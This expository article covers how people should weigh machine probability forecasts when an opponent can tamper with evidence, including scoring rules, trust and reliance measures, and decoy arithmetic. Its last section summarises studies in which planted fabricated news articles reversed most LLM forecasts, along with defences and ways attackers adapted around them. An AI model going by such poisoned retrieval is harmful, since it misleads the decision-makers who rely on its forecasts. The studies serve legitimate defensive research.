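# Relying on Machine Forecasts Against an Opponent: When to Trust Them and How Trust Is Calibrated

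## Probability forecasts, trust and reliance when there is an opponent

A machine forecast is a probability that a computer system assigns to an event, such as an attack within the hour, or to a classification, such as "this aircraft is hostile". Some of these systems are statistical models of past data, and others are language models that take in news and reports and return a number. People in defence, intelligence and fraud control increasingly receive such forecasts and have to decide how far to rely on them when an opponent would benefit if they got it wrong.

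Suppose a missile-warning system puts the probability that an attack is under way at 80%. Before looking at the screen, the duty officer would have said 20%, because there is no crisis and the launch site often tests rockets. She has a few minutes to decide whether to wake her superiors and put crews on alert. Acting on a false alarm may start a crisis that nobody intended, while dismissing a real attack would lose the only minutes in which a response was possible. To judge how far to trust the 80%, she would want to know how often an attack really came when the system gave that figure, and whether an opponent could have arranged what the sensors picked up.

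### Scoring a probability forecast

One outcome cannot show whether an 80% forecast of an attack was right, because the forecast also gives a 20% chance of no attack. Checking probabilities against events takes a series of forecasts, and weather forecasters worked out most of the methods for doing so. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, lists nine qualities of a good forecast, of which two matter most here. Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is agreement between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies. When forecasts are well calibrated, events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not.

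The usual score, proposed by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, combines the two. In its common form, it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty that is wrong every time scores 1, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose there are ten questions and the event happens in three of them. One forecaster says 30% every time. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the three events and 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the seven non-events, which averages 0.21. A second forecaster says 50% on four questions, of which two happen, and 1/6 on the other six, of which one happens. Her average is about 0.183. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, since their stated probabilities match the frequencies. But the first has only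 reported the base rate, which is how often the event happens in cases of this kind before anyone looks at the particular case, while the second has also told the decision-maker which four questions to worry about.

Now add a third forecaster, who picks out the same four questions but says 80% on them and 5% on the rest.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
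| First | 30% on all ten | Yes | None | 0.210 |
| Second | 50% on four, one in six on six | Yes | Some | 0.183 |
| Third | 80% on four, 5% on six | No | Same as the second | 0.228 |

The third forecaster scores worse than the first, who did not separate the cases at all. The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions themselves (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in all three rows), minus resolution, plus calibration error. Resolution lowers the second and third forecasters' scores by about 0.027 each, but overconfidence adds about 0.044 to the third's. Someone with a long enough record of the third forecaster could correct this by reading "80%" as "50%". The Joint Working Group notes that a biased forecast can still have good resolution, and that recalibration may improve it. Recalibration would not help the first forecaster, whose numbers contain no information about individual cases.

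Brier (1950) set out his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, where his main worry was forecasters who play the scoring system instead of saying what they think. His score gives them no reason to do this. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Brier also warned that a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster can commit to probabilities near 0 or 1.

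Brier scores are reported on two scales, so scores from different studies may not be directly comparable. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts and three rainy days, saying 30% every time scores 0.42, double the 0.21 above. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) still uses this scale to report on a forecasting competition run by the research agency of the US intelligence community. An uninformed answer to a yes/no question scores 0.5 there instead of 0.25, so comparing its results directly with scores on the 0-to-1 scale would make its forecasters look twice as bad as they are.

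Rare events create a worse problem. If an attack comes on one day in ten thousand, a system that gives 0% every day scores 0.0001, which looks excellent even though the system misses the attack. The standard remedy is a skill score, which measures improvement over a forecaster who always states the base rate. The second forecaster above has a skill score of about 0.13, and the system that always gives 0% scores about zero. However, skill scores need many events to become stable, so rarer events require larger samples, and nobody has a large enough sample for missile attacks.

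### Trust and reliance

How good the 80% forecast is and whether the officer follows it are separate questions. The second involves both trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour, though everyday speech doesn't distinguish them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, the officer's beliefs about the system (for example, that it caught last month's test launch) shape her attitude, her attitude shapes what she intends to do, and she acts on that intention if circumstances let her.

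People often do not rely on a system they trust. An operator may have no time to use it, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what she does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also have to rely on a system she does not much trust. An officer with only one working sensor, for example, has to rely on it whether or not she trusts it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do at the console, and Raees and Papangelis argue for measuring behaviour directly. Their review found 22 experiments that did so in a way that could distinguish appropriate reliance from mere compliance. Twenty of them used novices, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

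Lee and See also use the words "calibration" and "resolution", but for trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and it has good resolution when it changes noticeably as the system's ability changes. They add a third quality, specificity, which matters a great deal against an opponent. A person with high functional specificity trusts particular functions of a system to different degrees. For example, she might accept its count of incoming objects but doubt its guess at their target. Temporal specificity means that her trust follows the system's ability from moment to moment. An officer without it would keep trusting a sensor after an opponent began to jam it, because the sensor had worked well for five years.

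The field still describes failures of reliance in the terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off, misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which multiply when designers choose an alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

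Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice in favour of one's own judgement when the advice is better. It can persist even when the person has evidence that the machine is more accurate.

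Researchers usually measure reliance by asking a person for an estimate, showing her the advice, and then asking again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she covers, and *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) writes it as

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If the duty officer starts at 20%, sees a forecast of 80% and settles on 65%, she has moved 45 of the 60 points towards the forecast, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. A weight above 1 means she moved past it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can be misleading when the two are close. Someone who starts at 20%, sees 22% and ends at 24% has a weight of 2, although she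 has moved only 4 points. Some studies therefore fit one weight to all the answers together. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) observes that this gives more influence to cases with a wide initial gap.

A yes/no answer can't move partway toward the machine's, so researchers count how often people switch to the machine's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the machine's answer when it differs from the human one. It makes sense to consider only disagreements, because an officer who says "hostile" after the machine has said "hostile" may have relied on it completely or not at all.

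None of these measures shows whether the person relied too much. By the definition Raees and Papangelis favour, people should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This works for labels but fits probabilities poorly, because a single night's outcome doesn't make the 80% forecast correct or incorrect. Calibrated reliance on a probability has to mean relying on it as much as its accuracy in this kind of case warrants. If attacks had followed only half of the system's 80% warnings, a weight of 0.75 would probably be too high, even if an attack did follow this warning. The larger goal of most of this research is complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

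### What an opponent adds

A decision is adversarial when another party gains from the decision-maker's error and can influence the evidence, the event or the forecasting system. Such decisions tend to combine six difficulties: deception, adaptation, rare events, little feedback, time pressure and errors with unequal consequences. Only deception and adaptation require an opponent, but an opponent can make most of the others worse.

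Deception weakens the link between evidence and event. The likelihood ratio measures this link by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. An opponent who stages the signs of an attack without attacking, or attacks without showing the signs, pushes the ratio towards 1, which makes the evidence less informative. Adaptation means that the opponent changes his behaviour once he learns what the system looks for. The record used to check the forecasts then no longer reflects how he behaves.

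Rare events and scarce feedback are a problem for both the machine and the person using it. Benjamin and colleagues note that machine methods typically do well with sufficient historical data but are ill-suited to rare events and to situations that have changed in ways the data do not yet reflect. One question in their competition asked for the price of gasoline in Nairobi, which has a long record of past prices and an answer published a few weeks later. The duty officer has no comparable record of attacks, and she may serve for years without learning whether she reads the screen well.

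Time pressure leaves people no chance to look for a second source, and armed forces are deliberately increasing that pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command, in the war against Iran, used a targeting system called Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

The officer can have good reason to alert the crews even when she thinks an attack is unlikely, because a missed attack does more harm than a needless alert. If it would do fifty times as much harm, she should alert them at any probability above about 2% (one in 51). Someone who sees her act on a 4% warning might think she trusts the machine blindly, though she may believe the true probability is even lower. Other actions have different thresholds, and 4% would be far too low to justify retaliation.

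Three familiar settings show how well the definition sorts cases.

| | Missile warning | Card fraud | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adaptation | Yes, often slow | Yes, often fast | No |
| Rare events | Extremely rare | A small share of a huge number | Some, such as tornadoes |
| Feedback | Almost none on real attacks | Plentiful but incomplete | Daily |
| Time pressure | Minutes | Seconds | Usually hours or days |
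| Unequal costs | Extreme | Moderate | Often |

Weather events can be rare, urgent and damaging, but they don't adapt to forecasts. The Joint Working Group mentions fog at airports, where the consequences of missing an event are so serious that forecasters may be justified in deliberately over-forecasting it and accepting the false alarms. Last winter's record remains a fair guide to how far to believe a fog forecast, because fog doesn't change in response to it. Card fraud involves an opponent who forges identities and changes method when banks block the old one. This is manageable because customers report bad charges and a bank can compare its system's probabilities with thousands of outcomes a month and correct them, though it rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was honest. Missile warning combines an opponent with almost no record of real attacks, so the officer cannot use past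 cases to check whether attacks occur about 80% of the time when the system gives a probability of 80%.

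## How much weight a machine forecast deserves

Suppose for now that nobody is tampering with the evidence. Every morning an officer at a forward base receives a machine forecast of the probability that the enemy will attack that day, and she must decide whether to send her people into the shelters. The forecasts are well calibrated, and today's is 30%. How much weight she should give it depends on how much harm each mistake would do and on whether she knows anything the forecast leaves out.

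### When a probability is high enough to act on

Sheltering on a quiet day is a false alarm, which wastes a day's work. Give it a cost of 20. Staying out of the shelters on the day of an attack is a miss, with a cost of 80. If the probability of an attack is *p*, sheltering costs (1 − *p*) × 20 on average and waiting costs *p* × 80. She should shelter when waiting costs more:

*p* × 80 > (1 − *p*) × 20, which means *p* > 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%.

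A person should generally act when the probability of the event exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose an officer must decide whether to shelter from a possible attack, where sheltering needlessly does 20 units of harm and failing to shelter from an attack does 80. The threshold is then 20%. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of attack, the expected harm is 14 units from sheltering and 24 from waiting, so the officer should shelter even though there will probably be no attack.

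Both costs are extra costs compared with the right choice for that day. If an attack does 100 units of harm to people in the open and none to people in shelters, the cost of a miss is 100 − 20 = 80, because sheltering would still have lost a day's work, worth 20. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives the threshold in this form, with utilities in place of costs.

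The threshold also determines which forecasting errors matter. If the forecast is 60% and the true probability is 90%, the officer shelters either way, so the error does no harm. If the forecast is 15% and the true probability is 30%, she fails to shelter when she should. The Brier score penalises both errors, so a forecaster with a better Brier score may still be worse for this decision.

### Evidence the machine may already have used

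A patrol now tells the officer that the enemy's fuel trucks have gone back to their depot. In her experience this happens before one attack in six and before half of all quiet days, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of one third. (An opponent could move the trucks to mislead her, which would change the ratio.) The easiest way to combine it with the forecast is to use odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

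3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, which is a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%.

That is below 20%, so she should wait. But if the machine's inputs included satellite images of the same trucks, the 30% already reflects their departure, and multiplying by one third would count it twice. The probability is still 30%, so she should shelter.

The right choice therefore depends on what went into the forecast, which the officer can't tell from the 30% alone. If she can't find out, she can still weigh the two possible mistakes. If she counts the trucks twice, she will wait when she should shelter, for an average loss of 10. If she ignores them when they are new evidence, she will shelter when she should wait, for an average loss of 7.5. She should therefore shelter if she thinks there is more than about a 43% chance that the machine has already used the evidence.

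The overlap is often partial. The machine may have had no images of the trucks but may have used intercepted messages about a fuel shortage, which make the trucks' departure less surprising whether or not an attack is coming. The officer needs the ratio of the departure's probability before an attack to its probability before a quiet day, *given everything the machine has used*. If that ratio is above 7/12, the probability of an attack stays over 20%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is usually called correlation neglect.

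The same arithmetic shows why no fixed weight of advice can be correct. The missile-warning officer described earlier put the chance of an attack at 20% before she saw the machine's forecast of 80%. If she and the machine start from the same base rate and have separate evidence, the combined odds are her odds times the machine's, divided by the odds of the base rate. If her 20% was only the base rate, she has no evidence to add and should move to 80%, a weight of 1. If the base rate is 10%, both have found signs of an attack, and she should move to 90%, a weight of about 1.17. If the base rate is 50%, her evidence against an attack is as strong as the machine's evidence for one, and she should move to 50%, a weight of 0.5.

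People tend to blend their own forecast with the algorithm's. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which this habit led people to rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

### Calibrated on average, wrong in the disputed cases

In a hypothetical set of 100 days, the machine forecast a 30% chance of attack each day without any information about the trucks. Attacks came on 30 of the days, so the forecast was perfectly calibrated. The trucks had gone back on 40 of the days, and attacks came on 5 of those, or 12.5%. On the other 60 days, attacks came on 25, or about 42%. The forecast was too high on the days when an informed officer would have doubted it. Calibration averages over all the cases with the same forecast, but a user with extra information can tell those cases apart.

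In this example the officer can correct the forecast with simple arithmetic, but sometimes the correction is much harder to find. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez study yes/no decisions about yes/no events. Before a person sees the forecast, she forms her own confidence on a few levels, such as low, medium and high. They assume she is rational in the limited sense that a rise in her confidence or in the forecast, with everything else unchanged, never makes her less willing to act. They prove that in infinitely many situations no policy that fits this assumption gives the best results, even though the forecast is perfectly calibrated and her confidence is informative.

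The table below shows how often an attack follows each combination in a numerical example of a small construction from their proof. The six combinations that occur are equally common.

| Officer's own confidence | Forecast 30% | Forecast 40% | Forecast 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | never occurs | never occurs |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | never occurs |
| High | 70% | 10% | 70% |

Each column averages to its forecast, and attacks become more frequent as the officer's confidence rises (10%, 40% and 50%). With a threshold of 20%, though, a highly confident officer should shelter when the forecast is 30%, wait when it is 40% and shelter again when it is 70%, a policy that would be hard to guess from the numbers on the screen. An officer who is rational in the sense above does best by sheltering at 40% as well, which raises her average daily loss from 7 to about 8.7. Something like this could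 happen if a routine enemy exercise produced radio traffic that raised both her confidence and the forecast.

A more accurate machine might not solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the forecast equals the true probability given all the machine's data, because the person's confidence also depends on things that aren't in those data.

Their remedy is a property called human-alignment. If the forecast and the person's own confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the event must be at least as frequent in that group. The table violates this condition at a forecast of 40%, where attacks are less frequent when the officer is more confident. When alignment is perfect, at least one rational policy is optimal. When the frequencies are out of order by at most α (setting aside a small share of cases), the expected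 loss of some rational policy exceeds that of the best policy by no more than α times the sum of the loss from a miss and one and a half times the loss from a false alarm. With losses of 80 and 20 and an α of 0.05, that limit is 5.5 per decision, which is a loose guarantee because the best policy in the table has an expected loss of only 7.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the forecast separately for each level of the person's confidence. The system would ask the officer for her view first, then show a forecast that depends on her answer. On the 100 days above, if her confidence depended only on the trucks, it would show 12.5% when they had gone back and 42% when they had not. She should not adjust for the trucks herself, because the forecast already accounts for them. The method needs enough past outcomes at every level of confidence, which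 is a serious obstacle when attacks are rare.

### Tests of human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in data from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* They used 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. In every task, people raised their own confidence more when the machine's confidence was higher, as the theory assumes. Alignment was best for the cities, which was also the only task where people with advice separated the cases better than the machine did alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about the result.

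In a later experiment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*) varied alignment within a single task. They recruited 703 people for a card game, 302 of them only to supply data for recalibration. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and said how confident she was that a card drawn from the pile was red. She then saw the machine's probability and could change her guess. The machine's probabilities were calibrated by design, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When their first guess was wrong, players in the better-aligned groups ended on the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

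The theory explains only part of this. The best score a rational player could have reached was nearly the same in every group, so alignment probably helped mainly by making a good policy easier to find. Recalibration also helped much less than the main comparison might suggest. It cut the largest alignment error in the worst-aligned group from 0.20 to 0.12, but the rate of best guesses rose by only about 2 points.

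Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, ask how quickly someone could learn the best policy from experience. Without alignment, she has to learn separately what to do for every combination of her own confidence and the forecast, which makes 52 combinations if there are four confidence levels and 13 possible forecasts. Under perfect alignment, the best policy is a single forecast threshold for each confidence level, so she has only four numbers to learn. Let *H* be the number of confidence levels, *B* the number of possible forecasts and *T* the number of decisions. Without alignment, a learner's total loss compared with the best policy grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as √(*HBT*). Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of √(*HT* log *T*), which does not depend on *B*.

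Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed a threshold did better than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the census task, where higher forecasts did not reliably mean more frequent events. The learners were programs, so the result does not show that people would learn as fast. It also assumes that people learn the outcome whatever they decide, and that the machine and its alignment stay the same.

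### Always following the more accurate party

The officer could instead find out whether she or the machine is more accurate and always follow that one. We can test this rule by adding 120 days to the 100 above. The forecast on each of the new days was 5%, and attacks came on 6 of them. The trucks are as informative on these days as on the first 100. An officer with no forecast would shelter whenever the trucks had stayed forward, and one who followed only the machine would shelter whenever the forecast was 30%.

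| Policy over 220 days | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the machine | 70 | 6 | 1,880 |
| Follow the officer's own evidence | 92 | 6 | 2,320 |
| Use both | 35 | 11 | 1,580 |
| Never shelter | 0 | 36 | 2,880 |

The machine does better than the officer, with as many misses and fewer false alarms. But always following it costs 300 more than using both sources and sheltering only when the forecast is 30% and the trucks are still forward. The difference comes from the 40 days when the forecast was 30% but the trucks had gone back. The officer was right to wait on those days, even though she is less accurate overall. If the machine had already accounted for the trucks, she would have had nothing to add, and always following it would have been the best policy.

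The last row shows another way the rule can fail. Never sheltering produces 36 errors, the fewest in the table, but has the highest cost. If "more accurate" means making fewer mistakes, the rule would favour someone who never predicts an attack.

Ideally, people would follow the machine in the kinds of cases where it does better than they do, and their own judgment in the rest. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) uses this as its best possible rule for combining the two, but doubts that it describes how people take advice. Following the rule also requires more than the usual accuracy figures. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a machine's signal on its own from its value when combined with what the person already knows. Benchmark scores measure only how good the machine is on its own, but someone deciding whether to consult it needs to know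 what it would add.

Even if both parties are calibrated, their probabilities may not be enough to decide whom to follow. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers all fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes/no answer, with all errors counted equally. It proves that such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the *least* accurate party only if it essentially always follows the same party, except when another party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

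Following the more confident of two forecasters can produce more errors than following either one alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two forecasters judge fifteen cases. Both say 90% on nine of them, and the event happens every time. Both say 40% on four, and it happens twice. They disagree on the remaining two, each saying 90% once while the other says 40%, and the event doesn't happen in either case. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in nine of her ten cases at 90% and two of her five at 40%. If a probability above 50% counts as predicting the event, each makes three errors alone. Following whichever forecaster is more confident produces four errors, and so does averaging their probabilities. Checking each forecaster's record separately wouldn't reveal this problem, because it depends on which of them is right when they disagree.

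The theorem shows that every such rule fails somewhere, but not how often any of them fails in practice. Peng and colleagues note that methods which do combine judgements successfully need either independent judgements or data on how the parties' predictions and the outcomes vary together. The judgements of a person and a machine looking at the same reports are seldom independent, so the officer needs a record of what she thought before she saw each forecast, what the forecast was and what happened.

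### Measuring the cost of misplaced reliance

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses these comparisons to score people. Its baseline is the result of always following either the person or the machine, whichever does better overall. Its benchmark is the result of choosing as well as possible between their recommendations in each case. In the 220-day record, the baseline costs 1,880 and the benchmark 1,580, so combining the two can save at most 300. When the gap between baseline and benchmark is small, an experiment can hardly show that people and machines do better together, however well people choose.

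The framework divides a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely. It is what she would still lose if she followed the machine just as often but in the best cases. Discrimination loss comes from following the machine in the wrong cases.

The officer and the machine disagree on 102 of the 220 days, and the best policy follows the machine on 62 of them. An officer who follows it on all 102 loses 300, all of it reliance loss. Suppose a second officer also follows it on 62 days, but not the same 62. She follows it and shelters on all 40 days when the trucks' departure should have made her wait, but follows it on only 22 of the days when the forecast was 5%. If attacks are spread evenly over those days, she loses about 2,360, more than if she had always followed the machine or always followed her own judgment. Her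 overall rate of reliance matches the best policy's, so telling her to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would not solve her problem.

This distinction changes the interpretation of some earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with advice from a machine about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than either people or the machine alone, but explaining the advice did not improve their results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the machine. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the advice too often, but the resulting reliance loss was small. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was so much better than the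 participants that even a perfect combination of their judgments would have barely improved on following the machine every time. Telling participants how accurate the machine was led to less discrimination loss than highlighting the words behind its prediction, and about the same reliance loss.

The framework's main limitation here is that people must choose one of two recommendations. It does not yet cover someone who starts at 20%, sees a machine forecast of 80% and settles on 65%. It also does not distinguish people who misjudge the machine from people who misjudge themselves, although the two groups would need different help.

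*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the useful information in each party's answers as a share of the most that anyone could have extracted in the task. In an experiment with videos of faces, the machine's predictions contained about 65% and people's unaided decisions about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their decisions contained only 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

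## How an opponent can make a good forecast misleading

In the example so far, nobody has tampered with the evidence that reaches the officer. An opponent who wants to mislead her can plant false evidence, hide true evidence, change his behaviour so that past patterns no longer hold, or exploit what he knows about how she uses the forecast. He can do all of this without breaking into the system, which may still work as its designers intended.

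### Four ways to mislead

An opponent can plant false evidence, such as inflatable tanks parked in a field. The satellite image is genuine and the software may process it correctly, but the tanks are not real. Fake news has misled financial markets in a similar way. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites a fraudulent 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015, a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon raised its share price by 20%.

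A fleet that turns off its radios before it sails is withholding evidence. This is harder to notice than a decoy, because a lack of signals looks the same whether the opponent is doing nothing or hiding its preparations. It also gives an analyst a reason to delay a warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the analyst's choice between alerting her superior now and waiting until she knows more.

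Suppose smugglers switch from vans to cars once customs officers start searching vans. The smugglers haven't faked anything, but a van no longer indicates smuggling as it did in the data the officers' system learned from. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, describes this kind of problem as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. Retraining the model helps until the smugglers change their behaviour again.

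An opponent who knows how much the user trusts the forecast can also exploit that trust. If a garrison goes on full alert at every alarm, the opponent can wear it out with harmless exercises. If its commander won't act on a forecast below 90%, the opponent only has to keep the picture unclear until the attack, since even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 30% won't prompt the commander to act. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that dividing warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security, using Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War as case studies.

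### What decoys do to an alarm

Suppose a sensor detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without an attack, and one case in 1,000 is an attack. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, but the chance of an attack after an alarm is only about 8.7% because attacks are rare.

Now the opponent stages a convincing decoy in 5% of the cases without an attack, and every decoy sets off the alarm. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases, of which 100 are attacks.

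| | No decoys | Decoys in 5% of cases without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from real attacks | 95 | 95 |
| Ordinary false alarms | 999 | 949 |
| Alarms from decoys | 0 | 4,995 |
| Chance of an attack, given an alarm | 8.7% | 1.6% |

The sensor has not got any worse, and a test without decoys would still give 95% and 1%. But the likelihood ratio of an alarm has fallen from 95 to about 16. If *s* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *d* the decoy rate, then

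likelihood ratio = *s* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

A perfect sensor has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, so its likelihood ratio is 1/*d*. With decoys in 5% of cases, no sensor that the decoys fool can have a likelihood ratio above 20, and an alarm from a perfect one implies a probability of about 2.0%. Buying a better version of the same sensor would therefore achieve almost nothing.

A second sensor helps only if the decoys don't set it off too. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and their ordinary errors are independent. Without decoys, alarms from both would mean about a 90% chance of an attack. If every decoy sets off both sensors, that chance falls to about 1.8%. If only one decoy in ten sets off the second, it is about 15%. A second sensor that works on a different principle would be worth paying for, even if it were less accurate in ordinary tests.

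The officer usually won't know the decoy rate. If she thinks the opponent is equally likely to be staging decoys in 5% of cases or in none, an alarm from the original sensor has about a 2.7% chance of being correct. That is much closer to the 1.6% for a 5% decoy rate than to the 8.7% for no decoys, because alarms are more common when there are decoys, so an alarm is evidence of them.

Concealment similarly makes silence less informative. With the original sensor and no tampering, about one silent case in 20,000 is an attack. If the opponent hides 60% of his attacks, the rate rises to about one in 1,600, and the officer learns little more from silence than he already knew from the base rate of one in 1,000.

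### Planted news and one-sided news

Language models that forecast from the news are exposed to false evidence because anyone can publish an article. A typical system searches for articles about the question, adds them to the model's context (the text the model works from) and asks the model for a probability. Two studies from 2026 tested what an attacker could do by publishing articles alone.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built forecasters on small open models and tested them on 500 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, with 17.4 million news articles to search. They then added fabricated articles to their own copy of the news. One fabricated article moved 56% of the forecasts that opposed it across the 50% line. Five articles arguing against the system's original forecast moved 69–73% across the line and worsened the best forecaster's Brier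 score from 0.18 to 0.37. In one forecast, five articles raised the probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

These figures need some discounting. Adding five balanced articles on the same topic also moved up to about 30% of forecasts across the line, so part of the effect comes from adding any relevant text. Even on untouched news, all the forecasters scored worse than someone who always stated the base rate of 15%.

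More worryingly, the study found that the same articles shifted the forecast by almost the same amount whether they were attributed to major news agencies (21.5 points on average) or to obscure websites (21.2). A stricter relevance filter, together with instructions to respect base rates, made the forecaster more accurate on untouched news but easier to mislead. The filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the fabricated ones, because the attacker had written the fabricated ones to fit the question.

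Zhang and Stadie tested more capable commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets on sports, politics and the economy. Placing one fabricated article in the context reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. Simply rerunning the stock questions reversed 17%. The fabricated article changed the decision on a stock in 64% of cases, while a genuine article in the same position changed it in 22%.

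The models could not reliably tell fabricated articles from genuine ones because they had no information about events after their training. When the researchers showed them each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. When the models made forecasts, their written reasoning included doubts about the invented event only about 5% of the time.

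More thorough searching made a system more likely to find the planted article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater and a system from xAI based on its Grok model. Both run many searches and combine several forecasts. On stock questions, they found the article in 88% and 90% of runs, while a system that searched once found it in 17%. On political questions, the two systems reversed 63% and 74% of forecasts that had opposed the article, against 31% for the single-search system. On stock questions, they reversed 33% and 41%, against 33%. The news archives held fewer than 5,000 short passages each, so a planted article might be harder to find on the open web.

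An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the attack. On stocks, the untouched forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time and the manipulated ones 52%. The attacker couldn't see the future, so the direction he chose was right about half the time, and the manipulated forecasts mostly followed it. When he chose the wrong direction, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when he chose the right one, it rose from 46% to 86%. An army that plants stories about its own plans already knows which direction is wrong, so the 15% figure is probably the better guide to the harm it could do.

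Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences. One removed any passage that the model flagged as fabricated, which cut reversals from 74% to 23% but also discarded a third of the genuine news. The other split the news into eight parts, made a forecast from each and took the median, so that a single article could affect only one of the eight forecasts. This cut reversals from 82% to 14%. Attackers who adapted could get around either defence alone. The two together worked against four planted articles but less well against sixteen. They also changed 29% of decisions without an attack, compared with 9% when the researchers reran the undefended system. Splitting the news also requires control over the whole collection, which a system that searches the open web does not have.

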